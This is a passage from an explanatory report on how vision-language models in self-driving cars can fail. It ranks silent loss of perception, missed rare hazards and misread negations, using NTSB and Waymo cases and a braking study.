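A human check can also replace a correct decision with a wrong one. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin, in clear weather and daylight. Its software sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. The agency hasn't yet determined the cause. The question combines two conditions, so "No" could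 mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

### Three ways to rank the failures

**Silent loss of perception ranks first.** Glare and bad weather are much more common than any single rare hazard, and they can hide everything ahead at once. If the system doesn't detect this loss, nothing prompts it to slow down or alert anyone. The Tesla crashes are the best evidence for this ranking, since the warning failed along with the perception. However, many measured effects of image corruption on driving VLMs are small, and a car with lidar or radar has other ways to detect a vehicle ahead.

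Failures on rare hazards matter most, because a carmaker can't list every strange thing that might happen on a road and test for it in advance, as it can with fog. Rare hazards are also the main reason for adding a VLM, so a car may have little else to rely on if the VLM gets them wrong. Waymo's repeated recalls over school buses and construction zones support this view, although neither is especially rare for a large fleet.

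By contrast, a Waymo researcher said in a talk published by AI Engineer that current foundation models generalise well to rare events, after showing that Gemini had correctly identified an unusual scene. One example isn't much evidence, and the car didn't stop despite recognising a flood.

A model that overlooks a "not" can do the opposite of what someone asked. The image is undamaged, so a visibility monitor won't help, and the answer may sound normal. A carmaker can't control the weather, but it can largely prevent this failure by giving the planner fixed commands instead of free text. None of the NHTSA and NTSB records above involves a misread negation.

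For a car that drives with cameras alone, silent loss of perception probably matters most because the conditions that cause it are common and the error is likely to go unnoticed. The ranking is less certain for a car with several kinds of sensor, where the response to rare hazards may matter more.

### How the model's job changes the order

The same error can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The orders below are judgments based on what could catch an error, not measured risks:

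| The model's job | What could catch an error | Likely order, most important first |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a passenger's questions | The passenger, who can look outside | Reversed questions, rare hazards, loss of perception |
| Labelling recordings for training | People checking a sample later | Rare hazards, reversed questions, loss of perception |
| Planning the path from cameras alone | Very little, within a second or two | Loss of perception, rare hazards, reversed instructions |
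| Planning the path with lidar and radar too | The other sensors and a separate safety check | Rare hazards, loss of perception, reversed instructions |

Passengers can see that it is foggy, but they phrase questions in their own words. If a passenger asks "Is it unsafe to open the door?" while a cyclist is approaching, a model that overlooks the "un" would answer "no". The passenger might then open the door, especially if they rely on the answer instead of looking.

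When the model is used for labelling, engineers write the question once and can test it on a few hundred known examples, which would soon reveal a reversed meaning. They can also label clean images and add fog afterwards. A missed rare hazard is harder to find. At Waymo's rate of one long-tail mile in 3,000, someone checking recordings at random would have to review about 3,000 miles to find one such mile. The missed example would never reach the car's training data.

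People have little time to correct a path planner's mistakes. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, makes this argument in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), noting that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't click refresh. He was criticising competitors that rely on a single end-to-end AI system, so he isn't a neutral source. To address the problem, Waymo (2026) says it leaves instant control to the fast network and uses the VLM for slower reasoning.

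A VLM can also set safety limits without steering the car. In *VLM-CASE* (2026), a VLM judges the road surface and visibility from a front camera. This determines how hard the car may brake and steer and how much distance it must keep, and a separate controller drives within those limits. This controller completed all 54 emergency-braking trials, while a version with fixed limits completed 82% and another that used a VLM completed 76%. With only 54 trials, a true failure rate of up to about 5% is still plausible.

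When a VLM judges whether the road is wet or dry, the direction of the error matters most. Mistaking a dry road for a wet one makes the car drive more slowly than necessary, but the opposite error may lead the controller to plan harder braking than the tyres can manage.
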